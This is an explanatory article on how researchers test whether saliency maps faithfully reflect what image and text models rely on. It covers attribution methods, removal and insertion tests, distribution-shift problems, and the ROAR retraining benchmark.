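# Testing saliency maps by removing features, retraining models and planting known features

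## What a saliency map claims and why it is hard to check

A saliency map, or attribution map, gives each feature of an input a score that is meant to show how much that feature mattered to a machine-learning model's prediction. A feature can be a pixel, a word or a point in a time series. For images, the map is usually a heatmap drawn over the picture. The procedure that computes the scores is called an attribution method. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods since the early 2010s, mainly for neural networks, whose millions of parameters give people little idea of why the network produced a given output.

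Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine a network that learns to detect cancer from X-rays. The training images come from a general hospital and from a specialised cancer centre, which sees many more cancers and prints a small timestamp in the top-left corner of its images. Because the timestamp predicts cancer well, the network may learn to rely on it and neglect the tissue. It would then make mistakes on images from a clinic that doesn't print timestamps. An engineer who already suspects the timestamp can run each image with and without it and compare the outputs. But nobody can list in advance every artefact that a dataset contains, so engineers turn to saliency maps. If the network uses the timestamp, the map should highlight the top-left corner.

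In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of images had a pneumonia label, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Ranking the images by hospital alone predicted the pneumonia label with an AUC of 0.861. The AUC is the probability that a random positive image ranks above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. One heatmap highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame to mark left or right.

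That heatmap, however, came from a different network, which Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital. It is good evidence that the token reveals the hospital, but it doesn't show whether the pneumonia network used the token. That network could have used other parts of the image instead. On average, 73% of the regions in an NIH image were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

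In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) went further with networks that detect COVID-19 in radiographs. The networks' saliency maps often highlighted the left-right markers, so the researchers cut the markers out and swapped them between positive and negative images. An image that received a marker typical of the positive images got higher predicted odds of COVID-19, and the reverse swap lowered the odds. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. The swaps confirmed that the markers influenced the predictions, but most users of saliency maps have no such experiment to check the map against.

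### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well a saliency map reflects what the model relies on. Plausibility is how sensible the map looks to people. If the cancer network uses the timestamp in the corner of the image, a map that highlights the tumour is plausible but unfaithful. A map that highlights the corner is faithful, even though it will look wrong to a radiologist.

Researchers can easily measure plausibility by accident. One common check compares the map with regions that experts have marked, which assumes that the model and the expert use the same evidence. Another is to prefer clean-looking maps, although nobody has shown that a true map should be smooth. Zhou and colleagues give the example of SmoothGrad, which its inventors presented as an improvement because its maps are less noisy and more legible.

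A recent hospital study suggests that a plausible saliency map guarantees little. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH chest X-rays and examined 303,768 decisions per network at the NIH and at sites in California and Vietnam. For the better-localised network, which was convolutional, the peak of the saliency map fell inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5% of findings in the Californian benchmark, compared with 88.8% for radiologists asked to mark one point. Chapagai and colleagues then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and tested whether this separated correct alarms from false ones. At the NIH it did no better than chance (an AUC of 0.484), whereas the network's confidence scored 0.646. In Vietnam the maps were somewhat informative (0.618), but less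 so than confidence (0.685).

The maps could still be faithful despite this result. A network can use the right patch of lung and misjudge it, in which case a faithful map will look reasonable even though the answer is wrong. A reasonable-looking map therefore doesn't guarantee that the decision is correct.

Faithfulness can't be checked directly because no one knows which features matter to the model. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) observe in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who did know would have no need to estimate it. Comparing methods with each other doesn't help much either, because they disagree. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey trace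 much of the disagreement to implicit choices in the methods, such as what it means for a feature to be absent, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

### How the methods compute their scores

Nine methods come up again and again in tests of saliency maps. The simplest is the gradient. Write S(x) for the score that a network gives to some class, say "cancer", on the input x. The gradient method assigns to feature i the value

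eᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

which is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed very slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied it to image networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). Because the gradient describes only tiny changes, it can miss a feature that has already done its work: if a timestamp has pushed the score to its ceiling, a slightly fainter timestamp changes nothing and the gradient there is close to zero.

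Guided Backprop modifies the backward pass that computes the gradient. At each ReLU, a unit that outputs zero for any negative input, it also discards negative gradients. The resulting maps are crisper, but they no longer show the derivative of the network's output.

Integrated Gradients deals with the ceiling problem by starting from a reference input x⁰ that should contain no information, often a black image, and moving to the real input in k small steps. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the total change in the feature:

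eᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) × (1/k) Σⱼ ∂S(x⁰ + (j/k)(x − x⁰))/∂xᵢ, with j running from 1 to k

With enough steps, the scores add up to S(x) − S(x⁰), so the method divides the difference in S between the real image and the black one among the pixels. Hooker and colleagues used 25 steps. The scores depend on the choice of reference image. With a black reference, a pixel that is already black always scores zero.

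Three further methods apply a base method, such as the gradient, to J copies of the input, each with random noise added. This gives a map gⱼ for each copy. The methods differ in how they combine these maps, pixel by pixel.

| Method | Score for pixel i |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | mean of gⱼ,ᵢ over the noisy copies |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | mean of (gⱼ,ᵢ)² |
| VarGrad | variance of gⱼ,ᵢ |

The formulas can rank pixels very differently, although they look similar. The mean of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so a pixel whose gradient flips between strongly positive and strongly negative scores near zero under SmoothGrad and high under the other two. In a purely linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere, so its variance is zero and VarGrad gives every feature a score of zero.

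Grad-CAM uses a deep layer of a convolutional network, where each feature map is a coarse grid of perhaps 7 × 7 cells. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. It then enlarges the result to the size of the image, which produces blurry blobs because the grid is so coarse.

LIME and SHAP need no access to the network's interior. LIME hides random combinations of image segments, records the model's output each time, then fits a simple linear model to the results and uses its coefficients as the scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, with the features as players and the model's output as the payoff. A feature's score is a weighted average of how much the output changes when the feature joins each possible subset of the others.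 An exact calculation with p features involves 2ᵖ subsets, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that it is NP-hard in general, so in practice SHAP approximates it. SHAP also requires a choice of values to stand in for the features outside the subset. Different choices can change the scores substantially, and the title of *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) refers to the many versions that result.

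### Three meanings of "important"

People who call a feature important may mean any of three things. They may mean that it is associated with the label, so that knowing one helps to guess the other. This association is a property of the data and doesn't depend on any trained model. They may instead mean that a particular trained model relies on the feature, so that changing the feature changes the model's output. Or they may mean that the feature is useful, in the sense that a newly trained model could learn to use it.

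In the cancer example, the timestamp is associated with the label, but a network that learned to judge tissue would not rely on it. If a researcher blanks out all the tissue and trains a new network, that network will use the timestamp and may do quite well. This would show that the timestamp is useful for predicting the label, but not whether the original network relied on it.

The right meaning depends on who is asking. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue this for Shapley values in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, using examples from credit scoring and biology. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model did with the application. A biologist who fits a model to gene measurements uses it only to learn about the genes.

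It is hard to establish what a network relies on, even by examining its internals. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found that one of an image network's 144 attention heads concentrated on the top-left corner, where hospitals print text, in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. When they switched this head off in a version trained for diagnosis, the predicted label changed for 5% of images, at about the same rate whether or not the head had concentrated on the corner. Switching off three such heads doubled the changes but again produced no difference between the two groups. Muhumuza and Kalenzi infer that other components carry the same information, but the results fit equally well with the diagnosis never having depended on the corner text.

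### A feature that says nothing about the label

Association and reliance can come apart completely, and it takes only two variables to show it. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe two channels of a brain recording. One picks up the signal of interest, z, together with a disturbance, d, such as the heartbeat. The other picks up the heartbeat alone:

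x₁ = z + d  
x₂ = d

The label is z. Subtracting the channels gives x₁ − x₂ = z, so the best linear rule gives them weights of equal size, +1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Yet x₂ contains only the heartbeat and has no relation to the label. Statisticians call a feature a suppressor variable if it cannot predict the label by itself but helps a model cancel noise in another feature.

Let z and d each be +1 or −1, decided by separate tosses of a fair coin. Then x₁ is 2, 0 or −2. The values 2 and −2 determine z, but half the time x₁ is 0 and one can only guess, so a rule that uses x₁ alone is right 75% of the time. A rule that uses x₂ alone is right 50% of the time, which is chance. A rule that uses both is right 100% of the time. The example also shows that a feature can be useful even when a particular model doesn't rely on it. A model built on x₁ alone does not rely on x₂, but a new model with access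 to both would be 25 percentage points more accurate.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) works out a less tidy case, where the two features contain noise of different strengths, s₁ and s₂, with correlation c. The best rule then gives x₂ a weight of −c·s₁/s₂ relative to x₁. This weight is zero only if the noise is uncorrelated or x₁ has no noise, and it can be larger in magnitude than the weight on x₁. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a more everyday example, in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model corrects for age, which makes age a suppressor.

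Whether a saliency map should credit x₂ depends on what its reader wants to know. The gradient of x₁ − x₂ is +1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, so the two features tie in absolute size. Integrated Gradients, starting from zero, gives the input x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 the scores 2 and −1. Haufe and colleagues report that LIME and the usual forms of SHAP also credit suppressors, and their group regards this as a defect. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues against calling a feature important unless it statistically depends on the label. That is surely right for a biologist looking for disease genes or a surgeon deciding where to cut. But a map that left x₂ blank would misrepresent what the model computes, because changing x₂ by one unit while x₁ stays fixed changes the output by one unit.

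Haufe and colleagues object more sharply that "using a feature" may not be a clear notion. If the patient's heartbeat changes, both channels change together and the output x₁ − x₂ stays the same. Across the data, the output is statistically independent of x₂, yet changing x₂ alone changes the output. Whether the rule relies on x₂ therefore depends on whether the experimenter changes x₂ alone or the heartbeat behind it, and a test has to specify which. Similarly, an auditor who finds that a hiring model puts weight on an applicant's sex cannot tell from the weight alone whether the model exploits sex or corrects another feature for it.

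### Measuring association in bits

Association has a standard measure, mutual information, which is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another. Someone tosses a fair coin out of sight. The result is one bit of uncertainty. A friend who always reports it truthfully removes all of that, so the mutual information between report and coin is 1 bit. If the friend instead tosses a second coin and reports that, the mutual information is 0. In general

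I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y in bits and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains once X is known.

In the coin version of the suppressor example, the label z starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing x₁ determines z half the time and leaves the full bit of uncertainty the other half, so I(x₁; z) = 0.5. Knowing x₂ alone doesn't reduce the uncertainty, so I(x₂; z) = 0. Knowing both provides the full 1 bit. Information about a label therefore doesn't always add up across features, which is a problem for any method that assigns each feature one score. Mutual information is also a property of the data, so it can't be used to determine how a given model uses the features.

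### Removing features and planting them

Without a known correct map to compare against, experimenters have two main ways to test a saliency map, both of which alter the data. One is to remove the features that the map ranks highest and measure how far the model's accuracy or output falls. Some removal tests keep the trained model as it is, and others train a new model on the altered data, which raises the question of what the new model could use. Even a clear fall needs interpretation. For example, replacing x₂ with its average, zero, lowers the accuracy of the rule x₁ − x₂ from 100% to 75%. A map that highlights x₂ would pass the test, as Haufe and colleagues point out, but whether it should pass depends on what the experimenter means by "important".

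The alternative is to plant a feature, such as a watermark, in the training data so that the model certainly or very probably relies on it. The experimenter then knows, before computing any map, which pixels it should highlight.

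## Removing features from a trained model without retraining

The removal test that takes the least compute needs a trained model, an input and a saliency map. The experimenter ranks the pixels by their scores, overwrites the top few with a supposedly neutral value such as grey, runs the model again and notes its output for the class it originally predicted. The experimenter then does the same with the next few pixels, and so on. If the map is faithful, the output should fall early and steeply. Each step takes one run of the model and no training.

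Occlusion works similarly but starts without a map. A grey square slides across the image, and each position's score is the fall in the model's output when the square is there. Occlusion is therefore an attribution method itself, although researchers also use it to evaluate other methods. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used a 64 × 64 pixel square that moved 8 pixels at a time, which requires 441 runs of the model for a 224 × 224 image.

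### Curves and the areas around them

In 2015, Bach and colleagues tested saliency maps of handwritten digits by flipping pixels between black and white, starting with the highest-ranked. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended this pixel flipping to colour photographs. They replaced squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random colours, most relevant first (MoRF). Other tests use the opposite order, least relevant first (LeRF), where a good map should keep the output high for as long as possible. Samek and colleagues condense the fall into one number, the area over the perturbation curve:

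AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) ⟨ Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] ⟩, with k running from 0 to L

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the intact image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals, f is the model's output for the class, and the angle brackets denote the average over all images. Suppose an image has three regions and the output goes from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as they are removed one by one. The drops from the original output are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, so the AOPC is 1.7/4 = 0.425. Removing the same regions in a second map's order gives outputs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and an AOPC of 0.275. Both sequences end at 0.2 because all three regions are gone by then.

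Samek and colleagues compared three methods on 5,040 images from each of three datasets, removing 100 squares, or 15.7% of the area, from each image. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network while keeping the total constant from layer to layer, did best on all three datasets. All five researchers had helped to invent LRP. On one dataset, SUN397, gradient maps did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the network having been trained on a different collection of photographs, which made its gradients unreliable on SUN397. The test itself may be unreliable for the same reason, because photographs with squares of coloured noise are even less like the training data.

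Petsiuk and colleagues split the test into two scores. For the deletion score, the experimenter sets pixels to zero, starting with the highest ranked. For the insertion score, the experimenter starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order. Each score is the area under the curve of the class probability, and a good saliency map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Researchers still use both scores. For example, *Less is More* (2025) applies them to models that handle images and text together.

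Petsiuk and colleagues' own attribution method, also called RISE, hides random parts of the image thousands of times and scores each pixel by the model's average output when that pixel stays visible. On ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. RISE has an obvious advantage in this test because both work by hiding parts of the image.

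For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define two similar scores. Write m for the probability that the model gives to its original prediction, x for the text and r for the highest-ranked words:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)  
sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues average both over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and report random rankings for comparison. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.058 for a random ranking, 0.187 for LIME and 0.129 for the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly it draws on each word. Attention agreed better than LIME with the words that human annotators had marked, even though it scored worse on this measure of faithfulness.

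On one reading-comprehension dataset, LIME's sufficiency was negative (−0.079), meaning the model was more confident with a fragment of the text than with all of it. This may reflect how the model handles fragments more than it reflects LIME's ranking.

Similar tests exist for language models that generate text. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) removes the k highest-ranked parts of the input and measures how much the probability of the model's original output falls. It also adds up the scores within arbitrary sets of parts and checks whether removing sets with higher totals has a larger effect.

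### When the damage changes the prediction

A network trained on intact photographs may respond arbitrarily to grey or black squares, because their edges form shapes that the training data never contained. This distribution shift means that the output can fall because the image differs from the training images, as well as because it has lost useful evidence.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured this effect by blacking out 16 × 16 patches of photographs. When they hid a random half of each image, ResNet-50 predicted a few unrelated classes disproportionately often, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, which the scattered black squares resemble. Many predictions changed even when the least relevant patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was hidden,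 the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones.

Jain and colleagues then tried the removal test with four patch rankings: one from a LIME map of the ResNet itself, one from an identical network with a different random start, one from a different kind of network, and one that was random. Removing the top-ranked patches flipped the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate under all four, so the test couldn't distinguish a map of the model from a random ranking.

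Jain and colleagues had more success with a vision transformer, which takes an image as a set of patches, so an experimenter can leave a patch out instead of painting over it. When they removed patches this way, the transformer's own LIME map flipped predictions fastest, the map from its twin came second, and the other two had little effect. The ResNet's own map also outperformed the others after they retrained the ResNet on images with half the patches hidden at random.

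The test may have failed on the ordinary ResNet partly because the LIME map was already close to noise. Like the test, LIME hides patches to compute its scores. When Jain and colleagues repeated LIME with eight different fill colours, the top patches agreed barely more than randomly chosen patches would.

Deletion scores are also weakened by the fact that small, carefully chosen changes can overturn a network's prediction without removing anything a person would call evidence. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) notes that a search for changes with a large effect usually finds such adversarial ones. A map could therefore earn a good deletion score by highlighting places where the network is vulnerable to these changes. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) treats insertion as the main score for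 this reason. But insertion can also mislead. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that the classifier might mistake an oval region on a plain canvas for a balloon.

### The choice of replacement

Sarpong and Commey explain that an experimenter can make a feature "absent" by replacing it with a fixed value, with values from other examples, or with values that fit the remaining features. The last option keeps the input realistic but requires a good model of the data, so most removal tests use a fixed value or something equally simple.

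Each simple fill has a drawback. Black leaves a black pixel unchanged, so a test with black squares can't show that a network relies on a dark shape. The mean colour has the same problem with average-coloured regions, and it still creates edges. Noise adds texture. Blur removes detail but keeps the coarse colours, and Petsiuk and colleagues found that blurring small regions had little effect because a good classifier can infer the detail from the surroundings. They therefore chose a constant value for deletion, where they wanted the prediction to drop as quickly as possible, and a blurred canvas for insertion. But a fill may make predictions drop quickly because it damages the image more than other fills do.

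In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) removed the same randomly chosen words from text in five ways and compared the models' accuracy. Since the same words were removed each time, any difference must come from the replacement. With BERT, a language model, on film-review sentences, replacing words with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than replacing them with the model's own placeholder for a hidden word. Averaging over plausible substitutes from a language model was often more than ten points worse than the best method, perhaps because the substitutes introduced evidence of their own.

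The result also depends on which output the experimenter records. Classifiers usually end with a softmax, a step that turns the scores for all classes into probabilities that add up to 1. Each class's probability therefore depends on the other classes' scores. If black squares raise the score for "crossword puzzle", the probability of "flatworm" falls even if its own score hasn't changed. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) points out this dependence and therefore computes deletion and insertion from the scores before the softmax.

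### The case for leaving the model alone

Hooker and colleagues responded to the distribution shift by training new models on the altered data. But a new model may rely on different features from the original. The main advantage of a removal test without retraining, which remains despite the problems above, is that it queries the model whose predictions need explaining.

Hase and colleagues criticise the usual practice, but they concede that the cause of a fall is unambiguous within a single trained model. The features were replaced, and the model responded to the change. It might have responded differently if such inputs had been familiar, but it would then have been a different model with different training.

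Hase and colleagues call these scores "socially misaligned" because people expect them to reflect what the model learned from its data, but they can depend largely on the model's random starting weights and its designer's settings. Suppose a classifier learns to judge the sentiment of single words, and a tester replaces each word with a placeholder. The placeholder never appeared in the training data for this task, so the model's output for it depends largely on those weights and settings. Every score is computed by comparison with that output, so every score depends largely on them too.

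Both points seem right. The fall does reflect the trained model's behavior, but it can reflect how the model handles damaged inputs, which is rarely what the reader wanted to know.

Hase and colleagues propose training the model on inputs with features removed, like those it will be tested on. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label and most of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

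It also changed the test scores. On a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the best comprehensiveness score a random search found fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points. Hase and colleagues think unfamiliar gaps make it easier to find words whose removal drives the model's confidence to an extreme. The random search's results are also a reason for caution, because it beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons by trying up to 1,000 sets of words and keeping the best.

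### Features that can replace each other

Zhou and colleagues describe a problem that even a perfect fill would not solve. Suppose a model outputs 1 if feature x₁ or feature x₂ is active, and both are. Removing either one alone doesn't change the output, because the other is enough. If they are removed in turn, the first therefore looks useless and the whole change in output is attributed to the second. The same could happen when a model classifies a photograph with two cats.

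Deletion and insertion handle the case differently. Suppose there is a third feature, x₃, that the model ignores, and that removing a feature sets it to 0. The table shows the model's outputs as features are removed or restored in three possible orders.

| Order in the ranking | Outputs during deletion | Outputs during insertion |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
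| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

Under deletion, a map that ranks x₁ first and x₂ last scores no better than a map that ranks the useless x₃ first. Under insertion, the model's output rises as soon as x₁ is added, so ranking x₂ above or below x₃ makes no difference. The two tests behave the opposite way if the model needs both features (an AND instead of an OR), so it makes sense to report both scores.

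The example also shows that a map can become outdated during the test. Once x₁ is gone, x₂ becomes indispensable, but a ranking from the intact image doesn't reflect this. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) compared fixed maps with maps recomputed after each removal. With fixed maps, ranking pixels by the absolute size of their scores worked better than keeping the signs. With recomputed maps, signed scores from Integrated Gradients and a related method performed best. Advice to discard the signs may therefore reflect how the test is run more than how the network works.

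### Blurring the middle of a basketball court

Because damaging the input alone can lower the output, a removal test needs a control. Tian and Cohen (2026), in *Explaining Basketball Shot Classifications with Grad-CAM*, examined a video network that sorts clips from NBA broadcasts into eight classes, to find out whether it used the shooter and the net or relied on shortcuts such as the scoreboard. In the Grad-CAM maps of 20 clips, the highlighted regions were mostly near the centre. They then blurred a central box of 60 × 60 pixels in the 112 × 112 frames of all 1,121 test clips. As a control, they blurred a box of the same size at a random place in each clip.

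| Test clips | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intact | 69.3% |
| Random box blurred | 50.9% |
| Central box blurred | 43.7% |

Blurring the centre caused a drop of 25.6 percentage points, but blurring a random box of the same size caused a drop of 18.4. Only the difference of 7.2 points, or about 81 clips, can count as evidence that the centre itself matters.

Tian and Cohen conclude that the model relies on "task-relevant visual regions", though they call the audit preliminary and acknowledge that a central box doesn't separate the player, ball, net and background. The control supports the weaker claim that this network relies more on the middle of the frame than on a random part of it. Broadcast cameras follow the action, so this was predictable without a saliency map. Every clip got the same box, so the comparison can't show whether Grad-CAM was right about any particular clip.

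The control also overlaps with the treatment. A randomly placed 60 × 60 box that has to fit inside the frame covers at least 32% of the central box, and 61% on average. The random blur must have removed much of the same evidence, so the 7.2 points probably understate how much the centre matters. For the same reason, the 18.4 points aren't due solely to the image looking strange.

Tian and Cohen also tested each clip's own map. They blurred the highest-ranked 10% of locations, then the next 10%, and so on, and the network's confidence fell much faster than when they blurred locations in random order. That is better evidence for the maps, but Grad-CAM highlights connected blobs, while a random order scatters the blur, and the network can reconstruct scattered blurred patches more easily from their surroundings. A fairer control would move the same blob elsewhere in the frame or use the map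 from another clip.

### Deleting one patch from a model that has learned to expect gaps

Hesse and colleagues tried to remove the distribution shift while still testing every attribution method on the same network. They divided each image into 16 patches and fine-tuned the network (trained it a little further) on images, half of which had one random patch blanked out. At test time they blanked out one patch at a time, so the test images had only the kind of damage the network was trained on. The position of the blank patch was random and gave no information about the label.

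For each patch m, they compute Aₘ, the sum of the map's scores inside the patch, and Dₘ, the fall in the network's score for the class when that patch is missing. The in-domain single-deletion score is

IDSDS = the average over images of r(A₁ … A₁₆; D₁ … D₁₆)

where r is the Spearman rank correlation. It is 1 if the map puts the patches in exactly the order of their measured effects, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Because only the order counts, the score also allows comparisons between networks. An AOPC does not, since it can change merely because one network is more confident than another.

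The best general-purpose method on ResNet-50, a version of Integrated Gradients with random reference images, scored only 0.255. Grad-CAM scored 0.236 and the plain gradient 0.127. When Hesse and colleagues ran single deletions without the fine-tuning, Grad-CAM led by 0.342 to 0.261. The distribution shift therefore changed which method came first, but the two complete rankings were still similar, with a correlation of 0.89. After fine-tuning, the replacement value hardly affected the rankings. Those with a constant fill correlated at 0.99 with those from random fills and at 0.96 with those from blur.

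Fine-tuning weakens the test's main advantage, because the network being tested is no longer quite the original one. The change seems small, since ResNet-50's accuracy went from 76.12% to 76.92% and its probability for the correct class changed by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, another standard network. Those figures make it likely that the two versions use similar features, but they don't prove it. Anyone who can deploy the fine-tuned version avoids this problem, because the test then examines the model in use.

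Single deletion also makes the OR problem worse because it never removes two patches together. If either of two cats is enough for the prediction, each has a measured effect of zero, and a map that highlights them scores lower. Hesse and colleagues accept this limitation to keep the approximation simple. BagNet-33 got by far the highest score, 0.797. It adds up evidence from small patches, which leaves little room for such interactions.

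## Removing features and retraining the model

*Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed training a new network on images that already have grey gaps, to get around the distribution shift. This network can learn that grey doesn't help predict the label. If it is still less accurate than a network trained on intact images, the missing pixels presumably contained evidence that the remaining ones lack. Hooker and colleagues named the test ROAR, for RemOve And Retrain, and expanded their workshop paper into a conference paper the following year.

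Researchers still use ROAR. In 2026 Sarpong and Commey counted it among the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for distribution shift, although they noted that the computation it requires has limited it to small-scale experiments.

### The procedure

1. Train a network on the original images.
2. Use that network to compute a saliency map for every training image and every test image.
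3. In each image, replace the top-ranked t% of pixels with the mean colour, which is the average value of each colour channel.
4. Train a new network of the same design from random starting weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Do step 4 five times and average the accuracies.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for several values of t, and for control rankings that ignore the network.

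A lower final accuracy means a better ranking. Hooker and colleagues used two control rankings, one that puts the pixels in random order and one from a Sobel filter, a fixed formula that gives high scores to edges in the image. An attribution method should beat both because it has access to the trained network and the controls do not.

Hooker and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet (1.28 million training photographs of varied objects), Food-101 (75,750 of dishes) and Birdsnap (47,386 of birds). They evaluated 18 estimators, their term for procedures that rank pixels. The base methods were the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. They also combined each base method with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, using 15 noisy copies of every image, and squared the base scores without adding noise.

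Hooker and colleagues set t to 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. For each value, they made one version of the dataset without the top-ranked pixels and another with only those pixels. This gave 10 altered datasets for each combination of estimator and collection, or 540 in total. With five training runs per dataset, the full experiment requires training 2,700 networks, which explains why few people have repeated it at this scale.

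### What retraining changes

The original ImageNet network classified 76.68% of intact test images correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, the network's accuracy fell to 0.5%. Networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. A random tenth of the pixels is therefore enough to recognise most of the objects, so the original network's drop in accuracy is a poor measure of how much evidence was removed.

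The recovery in accuracy after retraining has two possible causes. The new network has adapted to the grey gaps, which is the purpose of retraining. But it may also have learned to use evidence that the original network ignored, and the accuracy figures don't distinguish between the two.

To check that retraining improves the test, Hooker and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 16 features, in which they knew where the signal was. They generated each example as

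x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with label y = 1 if z > 0 and y = 0 otherwise

The signal z and the disturbance η are random numbers drawn again for each example, and ε is a small amount of separate noise in each feature. The lists a and d each contain 16 fixed numbers. Only the first four numbers in a are nonzero, so only the first four features contain the signal.

Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and compared three rankings: the correct one, which puts the four informative features first, a random one, and the correct one turned upside down. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even with the upside-down ranking, which removes the twelve features without signal first. A tester would have mistaken the worst possible ranking for a good one. With retraining, the upside-down ranking did no damage until it reached the informative features. (The other twelve features do contain η, so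 a model can use them to cancel the disturbance, much like the heartbeat channel in the suppressor example. That complicates the claim that they are unimportant.)

### Reading a drop, or the lack of one

If accuracy drops after retraining, Hooker and colleagues consider it very likely that the removed features were informative to the original model, and they take the drop as a sign of a good ranking.

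If accuracy doesn't drop, they see two possible explanations. The features may have been uninformative to the model, either because they are unrelated to the label or because the model can't use the relation, as when a linear model is given a non-linear one. Or the features may have been informative, but others contain the same information. In that case accuracy may not drop until every copy is removed, which is one reason to test several values of t.

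A faithful saliency map can score poorly when features carry duplicated information. Suppose the cancer network from the X-ray example relies entirely on the timestamp, and its saliency map correctly ranks the timestamp first. A new network trained without the timestamp can learn to judge the tissue instead, so accuracy may hardly change and the map will score poorly even though it is correct. A conference reviewer of the paper by Hooker and colleagues raised this problem with a similar example, in which a model relies only on decoy pixels in the corners of digit images. The reviewer also asked what ROAR measures, since a saliency map is meant to explain how an existing model makes its decisions.

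Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a related limit with decision stumps, very simple models that ignore some of their inputs. If the ignored inputs duplicate the ones a stump uses, a random ranking of the inputs can appear to beat the best possible one. Computing new maps after every round of retraining fixes this, but they considered it unnecessary for deep networks, where every feature can contribute to a prediction. However, as the timestamp case shows, a network that can use every feature may still rely heavily on one, so the distinction between stumps and deep networks seems less reliable than they suggest.

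### Worse than random

The table gives the accuracy of networks retrained after Hooker and colleagues removed the top-ranked 90% of pixels. Lower accuracy is better, except in the first row.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68% | 84.54% | 66.65% |
| Random | 63.53% | 68.37% | 38.12% |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94% | 69.58% | 44.33% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 78.36% | 56.08% |
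| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% | 80.87% | 60.30% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38% | 75.69% | 59.76% |
| SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients | 69.77% | 82.90% | 64.54% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared with Integrated Gradients | 29.41% | 27.81% | 14.93% |
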